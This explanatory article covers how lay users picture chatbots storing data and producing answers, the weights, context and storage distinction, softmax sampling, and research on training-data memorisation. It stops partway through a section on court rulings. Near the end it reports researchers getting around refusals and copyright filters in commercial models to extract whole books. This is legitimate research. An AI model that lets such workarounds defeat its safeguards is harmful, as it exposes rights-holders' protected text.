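# How lay users think AI chatbots store data, learn and exceed human control

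## What a mental model is and where a chatbot system keeps information

An AI chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is a computer program that answers requests in ordinary language. Its core is a large language model, a program that a developer trains on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Most people who use chatbots are lay users, meaning that they have no professional training in how developers build them, but they still form their own explanations of how chatbots work. A common explanation is that a chatbot collects whatever people give it, looks up answers in that collection, learns from each conversation, and is growing beyond what anyone understands or can control. People act on all of these beliefs, although some are wrong and others are true only of certain products and settings.

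In the summer of 2023, a ChatGPT user wanted help proofreading his unpublished research paper. He pasted in a sentence or a few at a time because he feared that ChatGPT might remember the whole paper and disclose its ideas to other users before it came out. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes his case as P17, one of 19 chatbot users interviewed. His fear came from an earlier incident in which Copilot, an AI coding assistant, completed a classmate's name with that classmate's school ID number. Whether his precaution did any good depends on where the sentences went, and he had to rely on his own picture of the system to judge that.

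### Mental models and folk theories

Psychologists use the term "mental model" for a person's internal idea of how a system works, which the person uses to predict what the system will do and decide how to act. In his 1983 chapter *Some Observations on Mental Models*, Norman argued that these models have to be functional but are usually inaccurate. He watched people think aloud as they solved arithmetic problems on pocket calculators. They pressed CLEAR several times before each new problem, even on calculators that did not need clearing, but hesitated to press it in the middle of a problem for fear of erasing too much. Most of them had used several calculators and mixed up the features. Pressing CLEAR too often took almost no effort and meant they did not have to remember how each calculator worked.

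*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), an interview study, describes people who believe that a chatbot's memory lasts for only one conversation. When a chat gets stuck on a flawed instruction, they open a new one, which generally works. But this belief is wrong when the product has a memory feature, which carries facts about a user from one conversation to the next.

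A folk theory is an informal explanation of a technology shared by people who use or discuss it. The standard example comes from *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (Kempton, 1986), which found through interviews that some Michigan residents treated the thermostat dial as a valve, expecting heat to come out faster at a higher setting. Engineers consider this wrong, since an ordinary thermostat only switches the furnace on and off at a chosen temperature. People with the valve theory still correctly expect to save fuel by turning the dial down at night, but they also waste effort on needless adjustments.

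More surprisingly, a man who correctly understood the thermostat as a switch still misjudged how to save fuel. According to his wife, he thought turning the dial down at night was pointless because the furnace would burn more fuel reheating the cold house in the morning than it had saved overnight. He was wrong because he overlooked that a warmer house loses more heat through its walls all night.

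A chatbot user can make the same mistake. Someone who knows that a model does not change while it answers may conclude that nothing they type is kept, and overlook the company's logs. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) treats "remembers nothing" and "remembers everything" as equal misconceptions. It also points out that researchers and policymakers hold folk theories too, because "folk" refers to the kind of explanation, regardless of the training of the person who gives it.

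Users with confused mental models can also be cautious. Another of the 19 interviewees, P2, had no technical background. She pictured ChatGPT as a kind of search engine and thought that her inputs trained a personal version of the model that only she used. Yet she held back her short stories for fear that ChatGPT would pass her ideas on to others, which contradicts her belief in a personal version. P17, who had a technical background and a fairly accurate idea of how the model produces text, was just as careful with his paper. *Influencing Mental Models of Security* (Wash and Rader, 2011) made the general point about home computers that people with "wrong" models sometimes make good security decisions. Whether a belief is true and whether it leads to sensible behaviour therefore need separate evidence.

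### How researchers find out what people believe

Nobody can observe a mental model directly. Norman wrote *t* for the system, *C(t)* for an accurate description of it, *M(t)* for the user's model, and *C(M(t))* for the researcher's description of the user's model. Everything published about lay beliefs is a *C(M(t))*. For example, "super searcher" is Zhang and colleagues' label for how some people see ChatGPT, and it is probably tidier than those people's own models.

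Interviews give the most detail about users' mental models. Zhang and colleagues asked each participant to bring at least three past conversations and talk through them, then draw on a shared screen what the system does with a message. The interviewers explained how the system really works only after the participant had finished drawing. The researchers left the word "privacy" out of their recruitment material to avoid attracting mainly worried people. Even so, one person who qualified dropped out over concerns about sensitive data, and the researchers acknowledge that their sample may lean towards less sensitive conversations.

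Drawing helps because most people's ideas about data are vague. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 21 people go through the steps of booking a New York hotel with both ChatGPT and Gemini, using scripted prompts and a fake identity. The participants then sketched where the data went while thinking aloud. To draw an arrow from the chatbot, they had to decide whether it led to Google, the travel site or the hotel. However, the task can also lead people to form opinions they did not have before. One of Kempton's informants told him months later, "I didn't have the feedback theory until your questioning forced it upon me." After drawing her diagram, a ChatGPT user in the 2023 interviews said she had never thought about the matter before.

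Focus groups show how explanations form and spread. In *Into the black box*, Li, Kim and Lou (2026) found that people built their theories from terms such as "machine learning", from trying the chatbot out, and from comparisons with familiar objects. However, a confident speaker can sway the rest of the group, so focus groups provide weaker evidence of what each person would have answered alone.

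None of these methods can show how common a belief is. Eight of the 19 people in the 2023 interviews (42%) held the "super searcher" model. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share could be anywhere between about 23% and 64%, and this sample was not random. Participants came from a paid research platform and the researchers' own social networks, nine had a technical background, and most used a chatbot at least weekly. Interviews with 19 people can show that a belief exists and how its parts fit together.

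In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults what an AI system does when it answers a question. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a re-analysis of the public data, reports that 45% chose "looking up the exact answer in a database". The sample was weighted to match the adult population, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points, so the figure is far better evidence of how common this belief is than eight people out of 19. However, the shares for the four options (a database, a guess at the next words, a prewritten script, a human at the other end) add up to 100%, so people who had no idea aren't counted separately. Presumably some of the 45% hold a database theory and others picked the option that sounded most like a computer. Also, 42% of the respondents had never used a chatbot.

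Answers also depend on how a question is asked. Kempton cited an unpublished study of 43 college students in which 24% to 46% said they would turn the thermostat past the desired temperature to heat a house faster, depending on what the researchers had asked just before. In his own focused interviews with 12 people, two fully believed the valve theory and at least three partly believed it. He needed the student data and a Welsh survey to estimate that 25% to 50% of Americans held at least part of the theory.

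Research on chatbots has not gone much further. *Beyond PII* (2025), a study of what users think a model can infer about them, describes earlier work on language-model chatbots as mostly small interview studies and surveys confined to one country. Products also change faster than researchers publish. The ChatGPT plugins that Wang and colleagues tested had already been replaced when their paper came out.

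### Weights, context and external storage

Judging any of these beliefs requires a rough idea of what the system does. The most useful distinction is between training and answering.

The developer first trains the model by giving it incomplete text to continue. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* uses the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model's early guesses are close to random. After each round, the training process slightly adjusts the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determines what it produces, and the guesses improve over enormous amounts of text. Later rounds of training adjust the same weights further, using sample answers that people write or rate. Then the developer freezes the weights and puts the model into a product.

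A model's weights do not change when it answers. For each reply, the product assembles a context, which is one long text containing the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and anything added from files, web searches or saved notes. The model takes in this text and produces the reply piece by piece. A chatbot's tenth reply can draw on something in the user's first message because the product sends that message to the model again. To the user, this looks like learning. ChatGPT's answers improved so much within a single conversation that one of the 2023 interviewees concluded it was adapting its model to her personally.

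Lin separates three places where information can be kept: the weights, the context, and external storage. They differ in who can read them, how long they last, and what it takes to delete something.

A model's weights are numbers that people cannot read as text. The developer holds them, and anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1, but people find out what training left there mainly by putting questions to the model. OpenAI calls its models "learning machines, not databases" and maintains that they keep no copies of their training data. Lin is less absolute. He describes the weights as a lossy compression of that data and accepts that models can reproduce snippets, especially boilerplate and famous passages. Information in the weights lasts as long as anyone runs that version of the model, and it is hard to delete because no single entry corresponds to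 a given document. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in Large Language Models*, review techniques that change individual facts by editing the weights, and report that repeated edits readily cause unintended changes elsewhere in the model.

The context is temporary. The user wrote much of it and can scroll back through that part, but usually does not see the developer's instructions or every passage the product has inserted. The model can use the material only while it remains within the context window, the maximum length of text it can take in at once. In tests reviewed by Zhang, Li and colleagues, models made less use of information in the middle of a very long text than of information at its ends, which is one reason a chatbot can seem to have forgotten half of a document that is still in its context. Starting a new chat clears the context, apart from the instructions and saved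 notes that the product puts back in, but does not delete any copy the company has stored.

External storage is everything the company keeps outside the model, including conversation logs, uploaded files, user profiles and saved memories. It is ordinary data storage, and it most resembles the popular idea of a chatbot's memory. The company can read this data within the limits of its own policies and the law, and the user can see some of it, such as the chat history. How long the data lasts depends on the company's retention rules, which differ by product and account type. It can be deleted in the ordinary way because it sits in records that someone can find and remove. OpenAI, for example, offers memory controls, temporary chats that stay out of the history, account deletion and privacy requests.

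Lin places many of the privacy risks in this outer layer, so he proposes asking where a product stores information, who has access, and under what policy, instead of "does the model remember me?" He criticises the American Psychological Association for telling authors that the organisation running a generative AI "will likely have access" to what they enter, because products differ greatly in what they log and how long they keep it. He is right that the warning is inaccurate as a description, but, like the valve theory on a winter night, it errs on the safe side as a rule of thumb for someone with a confidential manuscript.

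The same text can be in more than one place at once. Zhang, Li and colleagues note that specialists disagree on whether a document that a system retrieves for an answer counts as external or contextual memory. In practice there are two copies, the stored file and the passage the product places in the context. Text can also move from storage into the weights of a later model. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. The company runs that training separately, after the conversation.

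Each sentence P17 pasted from his paper entered the context for a reply. The conversations then stayed in his chat history, which he told the interviewers he did not want to give up. If he worked through the whole paper this way, OpenAI held all of it, in pieces, in external storage. His precaution was meant to guard against a model retaining the paper in its weights. It may have lowered the chance that a later model, trained on those conversations, would reproduce a long stretch of his text, though it is hard to say by how much. It did nothing about the copy in external storage, which was more certain to exist than any copy in the weights.

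The popular picture of a chatbot combines several beliefs, each of which can be true or false independently of the others. People say that a chatbot looks up its answers, stores everything, learns from every chat and knows its users. These are claims about what information is in the weights, the context or external storage, and how it moves between them. People also say that nobody understands these systems and that nobody controls them. Those two beliefs depend much less on where the data is than on how far researchers can explain what a model does and whether anyone can correct or stop it.

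## Where people think the answers come from

*How do people think AI works?* reports an August 2025 poll of US adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research, in which 45% thought that AI looks up an exact answer in a database. Another 28% said that it guesses which words should come next, using patterns it has learned, 21% said that it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% said that a human in the background writes each answer. Word prediction is the accurate option, so 72% got the question wrong.

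Using chatbots doesn't seem to teach people how chatbots work. Among regular users, 27% chose word prediction and 44% chose the database, almost exactly the same shares as among everyone else.

People did somewhat better on how AI systems learn to write, with 39% choosing the correct answer, that they read huge amounts of text. Another 33% thought that programmers wrote down rules for writing, and 23% that people typed in answers to millions of questions. Since only 28% were right about what the system does when it answers, at least 11% of adults know that it learned from a mass of text but are wrong about how it answers. Presumably many of them think the system still contains the text and searches it.

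The poll's options were a little unfair. Several popular chatbots could search the web by August 2025, but none of the four options mentioned web search. Someone who had watched ChatGPT look up a train timetable would probably have picked the database as the closest match. The word "guessing" may also have put off people whose chatbot usually gives them good answers. The 45% therefore includes some people with a roughly correct idea of the product they use, and the poll doesn't distinguish them from people who think the model itself is a database.

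### How users draw it

Zhang and colleagues interviewed 19 chatbot users and had them draw what happens to a message. They identified three mental models of how ChatGPT produces an answer and placed 18 of the participants in one of them.

Four people held the mental model that the researchers call "ChatGPT is magic". In P8's drawing, which is typical, ChatGPT uses computing power to generate something, sends it to the language model, and gets the output back. She called the process a black box, and P10 described it as "some kinds of magic I don't know". People with this model know that a message goes in and an answer comes out, but have almost no idea what happens in between. Yet two of the four had a technical background, and all four used a chatbot every day, compared with only one of the eight "super searchers".

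The super searchers pictured a keyword search, either live on the internet or in a database taken from it. In P4's drawing, ChatGPT breaks the message down, picks out keywords, searches its database for them and tries to combine what it finds into an answer. P19 also imagined rules that match keywords to databases, P16 assumed that people helped produce the replies, and P7 thought that users' conversations were part of the data being searched.

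Six people described ChatGPT as what the researchers call a "stochastic parrot", a phrase critics of language models coined for a program that strings words together by probability without understanding them. P14 drew his message travelling over the internet to the company's servers, where it becomes "a big block of vectors" (lists of numbers) that the model uses to make its predictions. People in this group understood that a single trained model produces each word in turn from the user's message and the words already produced, and they did not expect a separate part that gathers information. All six had technical backgrounds, but so did P4, P10 and P15, who described ChatGPT in other ways.

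Seven of the eight super searchers were wrong that their chatbot searched the web, because they used ChatGPT-3.5, the free version, which had no internet access. P16 used Bing Chat, which Microsoft had connected to its search engine, so a live web search fairly described part of how it handled his messages, but he was wrong about the human helpers.

### How people arrive at these pictures

Li and colleagues identified three sources of folk theories: technical terms, trying a chatbot out, and analogies. Examples from other studies suggest how each one can lead people to think that a chatbot has a store of answers.

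The best-documented ideas about where the answers come from are analogies. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works. They recruited about 1,000 people online in each of twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024 and collected 11,790 usable answers. Software grouped the answers by meaning, and the researchers merged the groups into 20 common metaphors. The most common were a tool and a brain, at 10% each, followed by a search engine at 9%. A library or encyclopedia accounted for 5%. One person described AI as Google pretending to be human and giving the top answers without the links. Another compared it to "a librarian that can recite information about every book on the shelves".

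Search engines and libraries together make up only about 14% of the metaphors, far below the 45% in the Searchlight poll. Each person gave one metaphor for AI in general, and someone who compares it to a computer or an assistant may well think that it looks things up, so the 14% is better read as the share of people who think first of looking things up. Over the period, search engines became less common and libraries more common, though each trend rests on only twelve monthly figures. The share of metaphors that treated AI as human-like rose by 34%.

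The same analogy can convey opposite ideas. OpenAI compares ChatGPT to a teacher who has studied a lot and can explain concepts without storing the materials she learned from. A respondent in Cheng and colleagues' survey compared AI to a professor "because it always has the answer".

Technical terms cause a similar problem. To developers, "machine learning" means the training that adjusts a model's weights before anyone uses it. In ordinary language, learning goes on all the time and is largely a matter of taking in facts. Another respondent wrote that AI is like a child who "absorbs and learns from those around it", which is a reasonable reading of the term if nobody has explained its technical meaning.

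Trying out a chatbot is less informative than it might seem, because a correct answer looks the same whether the system found it or generated it. Mistakes can even strengthen the belief that answers come from a store. For *Action, Ease & Personalization* (2026), the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), a research organisation, interviewed 53 people in India and the United States who used chatbots at least weekly. *Where Information Comes From*, the section on how they understand chatbots, describes one interviewee who asked about college football games and got the previous year's schedule. Another noticed that all the linked articles were from early 2024. Such replies naturally suggest that the chatbot has a collection of documents that nobody has updated, which may have been close to the truth in the case of the linked articles.

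### How a model predicts the next word

Suppose that someone asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia, that the product does no web search, and that the reply so far is "The capital of Australia is". The next word comes about as follows:

1. The software splits the whole context, including the question and the unfinished reply, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers.
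2. The model combines these numbers with its weights in a long series of calculations. The result is a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has tens of thousands of entries or more.
3. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.
4. The software picks a token according to those probabilities and adds it to the reply. Then it repeats the process with the longer text, until it picks a special token that marks the end.

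The softmax formula raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides the result by the total for all the candidates:

probability of a word = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all candidates

With only three candidates and invented scores, the calculation looks like this:

| Next word | Score | e^score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2.0 | 7.389 | 7.389 ÷ 11.212 ≈ 0.66 |
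| Sydney | 1.0 | 2.718 | 2.718 ÷ 11.212 ≈ 0.24 |
| Melbourne | 0.1 | 1.105 | 1.105 ÷ 11.212 ≈ 0.10 |

The exponential makes every value positive, and a lead of one point always makes a word about 2.7 times as probable. If the software simply takes the most probable word, the answer is Canberra. Chatbots often draw at random in proportion to the probabilities instead, which makes their text more varied. With these scores, about one reply in four would then name Sydney. (A good model gives Canberra a far bigger lead than this.)

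Developers can adjust how much chance matters by dividing all the scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, Canberra's probability rises to about 0.86, and at 2 it falls to about 0.50. This randomness is one reason the same question can get different answers, which would be odd if the chatbot were looking up a stored answer.

The software does not open a record about Australia during any of these steps. Models can reproduce some passages word for word, but the information about Canberra is spread across many weights that also affect the answers to other questions.

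A search can also come back empty, whereas a model always has a next word to pick, because the probabilities add up to 1 however weak the candidates are. A model produces "I don't know" only if those words get high scores. Developers can train a model to make that more likely, but the response is still a prediction, so the model can produce it when it could have answered correctly, or give a wrong answer instead.

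"Guessing" is still a rather poor word for this. Predicting text well takes a lot of information about grammar, facts and how arguments usually continue. Later rounds of training also change the scores, so the most probable word isn't simply the most common one on the web. Many recent models also generate a long passage of working before the final answer, and each step becomes part of the context for the next. CNTI states as settled fact that chatbots answer from patterns and algorithms and "not based on reasoning", but researchers disagree about this.

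### When a chatbot does look things up

Many products add retrieval: they find relevant passages on the web or in stored files and place them in the context. In a typical web search, the model writes a search query, and the product sends it to a search engine and adds the text of some of the results to the context, along with the user's question. The model then predicts a reply as before. If one of the retrieved pages names Canberra as the capital, "Canberra" gets a much higher score. Uploaded files work similarly, except that the product may insert a short file whole.

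OpenAI uses different programs to collect web pages for training and for search. According to Axios' *What OpenAI knows about you* (2024), a program called GPTBot collects pages for training future models, and website owners can block it. Another program, OAI-SearchBot, helps ChatGPT find and link to pages in its search results, and OpenAI says it doesn't use this one for training. ChatGPT can therefore link to a page that was never in its training data, and its answers can also be influenced by training pages that it doesn't list as sources.

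The database belief is therefore wrong about answers that come from the weights alone. It is partly right when a product searches the web or a file, because something has been looked up, but the user usually doesn't get back "the exact answer". The model still composes the reply, and it can leave out a qualification, merge two sources or state something that neither contains. One sentence may come from a linked page and the next from the weights, and the reader often can't tell which.

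The belief was also less accurate in 2023 than it is now. The seven super searchers who used ChatGPT-3.5 described something their chatbot could not do. By October 2025, CNTI's interviewees were opening lists of sources and hovering over links to see which sites an answer came from. Someone who has always pictured a search engine now describes the product more accurately, without having learned anything about the model.

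### What each picture leads people to expect about errors

How people think a chatbot works should affect which mistakes they expect, but they can know about its mistakes without understanding how it works. A "hallucination" is a false statement that a model produces as fluently as a true one. In the Searchlight poll, 51% of adults knew roughly what the term means, while 21% thought it means that the AI creates images in its mind and 18% that it gets overwhelmed by too many questions. Only 28% chose word prediction as the way AI answers, so at least 23% of adults know that AI makes things up but have a wrong idea of how it answers. People who don't use chatbots were slightly more likely than users to know the term, 52% to 49%.

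Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers in a database or through a search will expect them to be correct unless the source is wrong, out of date or missing, and so may expect too much. For *GenAI-101*, Rismanchian, Babar and Doroudi (2025) surveyed 568 US undergraduates in the spring of 2024. Of those who mainly used ChatGPT-3.5, 44% thought it likely that their chatbot could correctly name the winner of that year's Super Bowl. A search engine could have answered that easily, but ChatGPT-3.5 had no internet access and its training data ended before the game.

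Links strengthen this expectation. Most of CNTI's interviewees treated the presence of sources as proof that an answer was accurate, and few regularly opened the links. One American saw no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to". An Indian interviewee called chatbots "nothing but a library". CNTI attributes this partly to the human terms people use for chatbots, since a chatbot that has "read" and "understood" a page would be expected to summarize it faithfully. Only one of the 53 interviewees wondered how much of an answer came from each source.

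The ways people check answers are consistent with these beliefs. Interviewees' most common method was to compare two chatbots, which would be a good test if each had its own independent collection. But developers train their models on much of the same public text, so two chatbots can easily make the same mistake. Some people told the chatbot to use only "verified" references. That may improve what the product retrieves, but the reply can still misstate it. Following the link and reading the page is a much better check, but only a few did so.

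It is less clear that the database belief makes people trust chatbots more overall. *How do people think AI works?* suggests that it leads to unwarranted trust, which is plausible, but does not compare trust between people who chose the database and those who chose something else. People also know that a search can return bad information. In *Do we trust ChatGPT as much as Google Search and Wikipedia?*, a study of 14 users based on a focus group and interviews, not everyone trusted ChatGPT as much as the other two. The participants cared, among other things, about how complete the information seemed and whether anyone appeared to control what was included. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that, among Americans who get news from chatbots, about half at least sometimes come across news there that they think is inaccurate, and only 24% say it is easy to tell what is true.

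The poll did not ask people who chose a script or a human writer what they expect to go wrong. A script should give the same answer every time and visibly fail when a question isn't covered, as many older customer-service chatbots did. Someone who thinks a chatbot follows a script has little reason to doubt a detailed answer to an unusual question, because they would assume somebody wrote it in advance. The 6% who think a human writes the answers would presumably expect ordinary human mistakes, and might expect the writer to admit not knowing something.

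People who think of ChatGPT as magic have no particular reason to expect one kind of error over another. They have to judge it by its results or by what it tells them about itself. P15, one of the four such people in the 2023 interviews, asked ChatGPT whether it could explain his detailed medical results, then gave them to it. Its assurance that it could was predicted text, so it was weak evidence that the explanation would be right.

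Not everyone blames the system when a chatbot gets something wrong. In *Error Imaginations*, Knor (2025) ran two focus groups with 24 German university students, using invented chatbot replies to political questions. The students attributed errors to unavoidable technical limits or to mistakes by the user. Most had never used a chatbot for political information, and many avoided it because of errors they imagined. This is an early analysis based on field notes, but blaming the user fits what CNTI saw in regular users. They responded to a wrong answer by correcting the chatbot or rewording the question, and kept using it.

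People who think chatbots work by predicting words should expect that any sentence can be wrong, even one with a confident tone or an exact figure. There is some evidence that this kind of knowledge helps. Rismanchian and colleagues gave their students 14 questions about how generative AI works and its limits, then asked how likely a chatbot was to succeed at each of 17 tasks. They compared the ratings with how three chatbots did in their own tests. For each additional unit on the knowledge scale, the share of tasks on which a student overestimated the chatbots was about six percentage points lower. This is only a correlation, and students who know more about AI may simply have seen it fail more often.

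Thinking of chatbots as next-word predictors can also mislead people, because next-word prediction describes how a chatbot produces text and is a poor guide to which tasks a particular model will fail. When the same students were asked whether a chatbot could list five words with exactly two *a*'s each, 84% rated success "very likely", but the chatbots of March 2024 tended to offer words like "banana". A student who reasoned that a word predictor can't count would have been right then but wrong about many of today's chatbots, which are much better at such tasks. Computer science students already underestimated the chatbots on 15% of the tasks, compared with 12% for the other students.

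## How much of its training data a model keeps

A model that composes its answers could still contain the text it learned from, and people disagree about whether it does, in court as well as in conversation. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) describes two opposite claims in the dozens of copyright lawsuits over language models. Authors argue that a model is a giant copying machine that stores their works and recombines them. Technology companies answer that it holds only statistical correlations and does not copy any particular work.

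A model is far too small to hold all of its training data, and most tested models can't reproduce most books. But a few can produce a whole novel almost word for word, so their weights must hold the text in some form. Lin lists "LLMs just memorize the training data" as one of six misconceptions because it implies that every output is copied text. He suggests asking whether a particular output matches the training data word for word, or nearly so.

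### What counts as memorised

Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce parts of its training data verbatim or nearly so. The usual test is to give the model the beginning of a passage from its training data and check whether it continues with exactly the same words. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a training text that contains "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model is given "My phone number is" and continues with "555-6789", it can reproduce the text. In practice, researchers usually require an exact match of 50 tokens, roughly 25 to 40 words.

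A 50-token match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, because the probabilities of the individual tokens multiply. Even if a model gives each correct token a probability of 90%, the chance of producing all 50 is 0.9^50, about 0.5%. Ordinary prose is much less predictable than that. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as memorised if the model has at least a 0.1% chance of producing it exactly, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token.

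They checked this threshold on books that came out after the models' training had ended. Apart from copyright notices and famous quotations, no passage came close to it. In one novel, the likeliest of about 62,000 passages had a roughly one in 10 quadrillion chance of being generated. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out in *How much do language models memorize?* that a correct output doesn't prove memorisation, since a model can add two numbers correctly without having seen the sum before. The results from the new books largely answer this objection, because a model can't work out the next 50 tokens of a novel the way it can work out a sum.

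The test also misses short details such as phone numbers and passwords, which are much shorter than 50 tokens. Earlier researchers had already recovered phone numbers and other personal information from language models. A model that doesn't reproduce a 50-token passage may still have kept a detail that matters a great deal to one person.

### Why models keep some passages and lose others

Repetition is the best-documented cause of memorization. Each time a passage comes up, training adjusts the model's weights to make that passage slightly more probable. Other texts then change the weights in other ways. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) followed this process in Pythia, a family of open models. It found that other training data partly undid the effect of repeated passages, which explains why a model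 needs to see such a passage so many times before memorizing it.

Carlini and colleagues measured how repetition affects memorisation in models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, by comparing passages that occurred between 2 and 900 times. The models rarely reproduced passages with only a few copies. Each doubling of the number of copies raised the share they reproduced by about the same number of percentage points. Developers therefore try to remove duplicates before training. *Merlin* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which removing exact duplicates cut verbatim memorisation about tenfold. Near-duplicates are harder to find and, according to the same review, contribute about 80% as much to memorisation as exact copies.

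Larger models also memorise more. In a sample that Carlini and colleagues deliberately filled with repeated text, a tenfold increase in model size raised the share of reproduced passages by 19 percentage points. To check whether larger models were simply better at guessing, they gave the same passages to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for a model of similar size trained on the Pile, the collection the passages came from. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) found that memorisation still rises with size in newer models.

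How much a model retains of a text also depends on how much other text it is trained on. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and other material into training data up to 256 times, choosing at random how often each item appeared. They then trained models on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. A password that appeared once in the smaller collection left a stronger trace than the same password in the larger one. Models could also forget sensitive text that appeared early in training and was not repeated.

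### How much fits in the weights

Researchers measure a model's size by its number of parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. Morris and colleagues estimated how much each parameter can hold by training small models on random strings of tokens. Random strings have no grammar or facts to learn, so a model can only get better at predicting them by memorising them. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore held 11 bits of information (a bit is a single 0 or 1), and each string held 64 × 11 = 704 bits.

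The researchers trained the same model on larger and larger sets of strings until the total number of bits it had memorised stopped rising. A model with 6.9 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, the equivalent of about 36,000 strings. Across the models they tested, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter.

If that rate also holds for a model with 70 billion parameters, its capacity works out as follows:

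70 billion parameters × 3.6 bits = 252 billion bits

252 billion bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 31.5 billion bytes, or about 31 gigabytes

Developers now train models of this size on around 15 trillion tokens. At about four bytes per token, that is 60 terabytes of plain text. The model's capacity is about 0.05% of the size of its training data.

This is a rough figure. Morris and colleagues measured the rate on models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, so a 70-billion-parameter model is 3,500 times the size of the largest they tested. Other methods give lower rates. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented facts and found a limit of about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) notes that this fell to 1 bit when each fact appeared 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be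 to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits in another experiment with small models.

| Bits per parameter | Capacity of a 70-billion-parameter model | Share of 60 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 31.5 gigabytes | 0.05% |
| 2 | 17.5 gigabytes | 0.03% |
| 0.8 | 7 gigabytes | 0.01% |

Allowing for compression raises the share of the training data that a model could hold, because text is redundant and a good compression program can shrink it considerably without losing information. Morris and colleagues put 15 trillion tokens at about 7 terabytes, or half a byte per token, which would fit heavily compressed text. A capacity of 31.5 gigabytes is about 0.45% of those 7 terabytes. Whether the training data is measured compressed or uncompressed, more than 99% of it can't be in the weights.

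But 31 gigabytes is still enough for more than 60,000 novels of 80,000 words, at about half a megabyte each, if the model held nothing else. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that even a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain. A model that keeps only a tiny share of its training data on average may therefore still have kept a particular book.

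When Morris and colleagues switched from random strings to ordinary web text, the models memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity. After that, they memorised less of each passage and became better at predicting text outside their training data.

### Books that researchers recovered

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers have used for training. The researchers picked half of the books at random and chose the rest partly for their popularity and partly because their authors were suing Meta. For most of the books, most of the models reproduced little beyond the copyright notice.

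Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and George Orwell's *1984*. The researchers got the model to generate the whole Harry Potter novel from its first few words. The result scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the original.

The table compares Harry Potter with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. It shows what share of each book falls in passages that a model had at least a 1% chance of continuing word for word. All three models had both books in their training data.

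| Model | *Harry Potter* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

The books most likely differ in this way because people have quoted and copied Harry Potter all over the web. The difference between the two Llama models, which are almost the same size, must come from how Meta trained them. Cooper and colleagues can't say exactly which choices mattered, and they say the causes of memorisation aren't fully understood.

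Commercial chatbots have extra safeguards, including training to refuse such requests and filters that block copyrighted text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested these safeguards in *Extracting books from production language models*. In August and September 2025, they tried to recover 13 books from four commercial models, counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. For the first Harry Potter book, they recovered 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused to continue the book until the researchers got around their safeguards. Gemini and Grok complied with the first request, but the researchers also had to get around Gemini's protection against reciting copyrighted text, which interrupted some early trials.

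The researchers used different settings for each model, so these figures can't be used to rank the models. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% reflects a safeguard as well as what it had memorised. Most attempts with the in-copyright books recovered 10% or less, even though the researchers had mostly picked books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised. As a control, they tested a novel from July 2025, which was too recent for any of the four models to have been trained on, and recovered nothing.

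All of these results come from people who were trying to extract training text. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) examines what models reproduce when nobody is trying to extract it. It tests three models whose complete training data is public, which made it possible to check every output against that data. When the models continued ordinary sentences, at most 3 in 10,000 outputs were exact copies of 50 tokens or more. When they continued actual training documents, the figure was between 14 and 52 in 10,000. With no prompt, the models often copied as much as they did when continuing training documents, but this was mostly duplicated licences, computer code and templates. The ordinary sentences weren't real user requests, so the rate for everyday chatbot use could be different.

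### Courts and regulators

In November 2025 two courts reached opposite conclusions within a week of each other. The Munich regional court ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, in a case about song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the court held that both the lyrics in the output and the lyrics memorised in the model can be infringing copies. OpenAI's appeal was pending when they wrote in January 2026.

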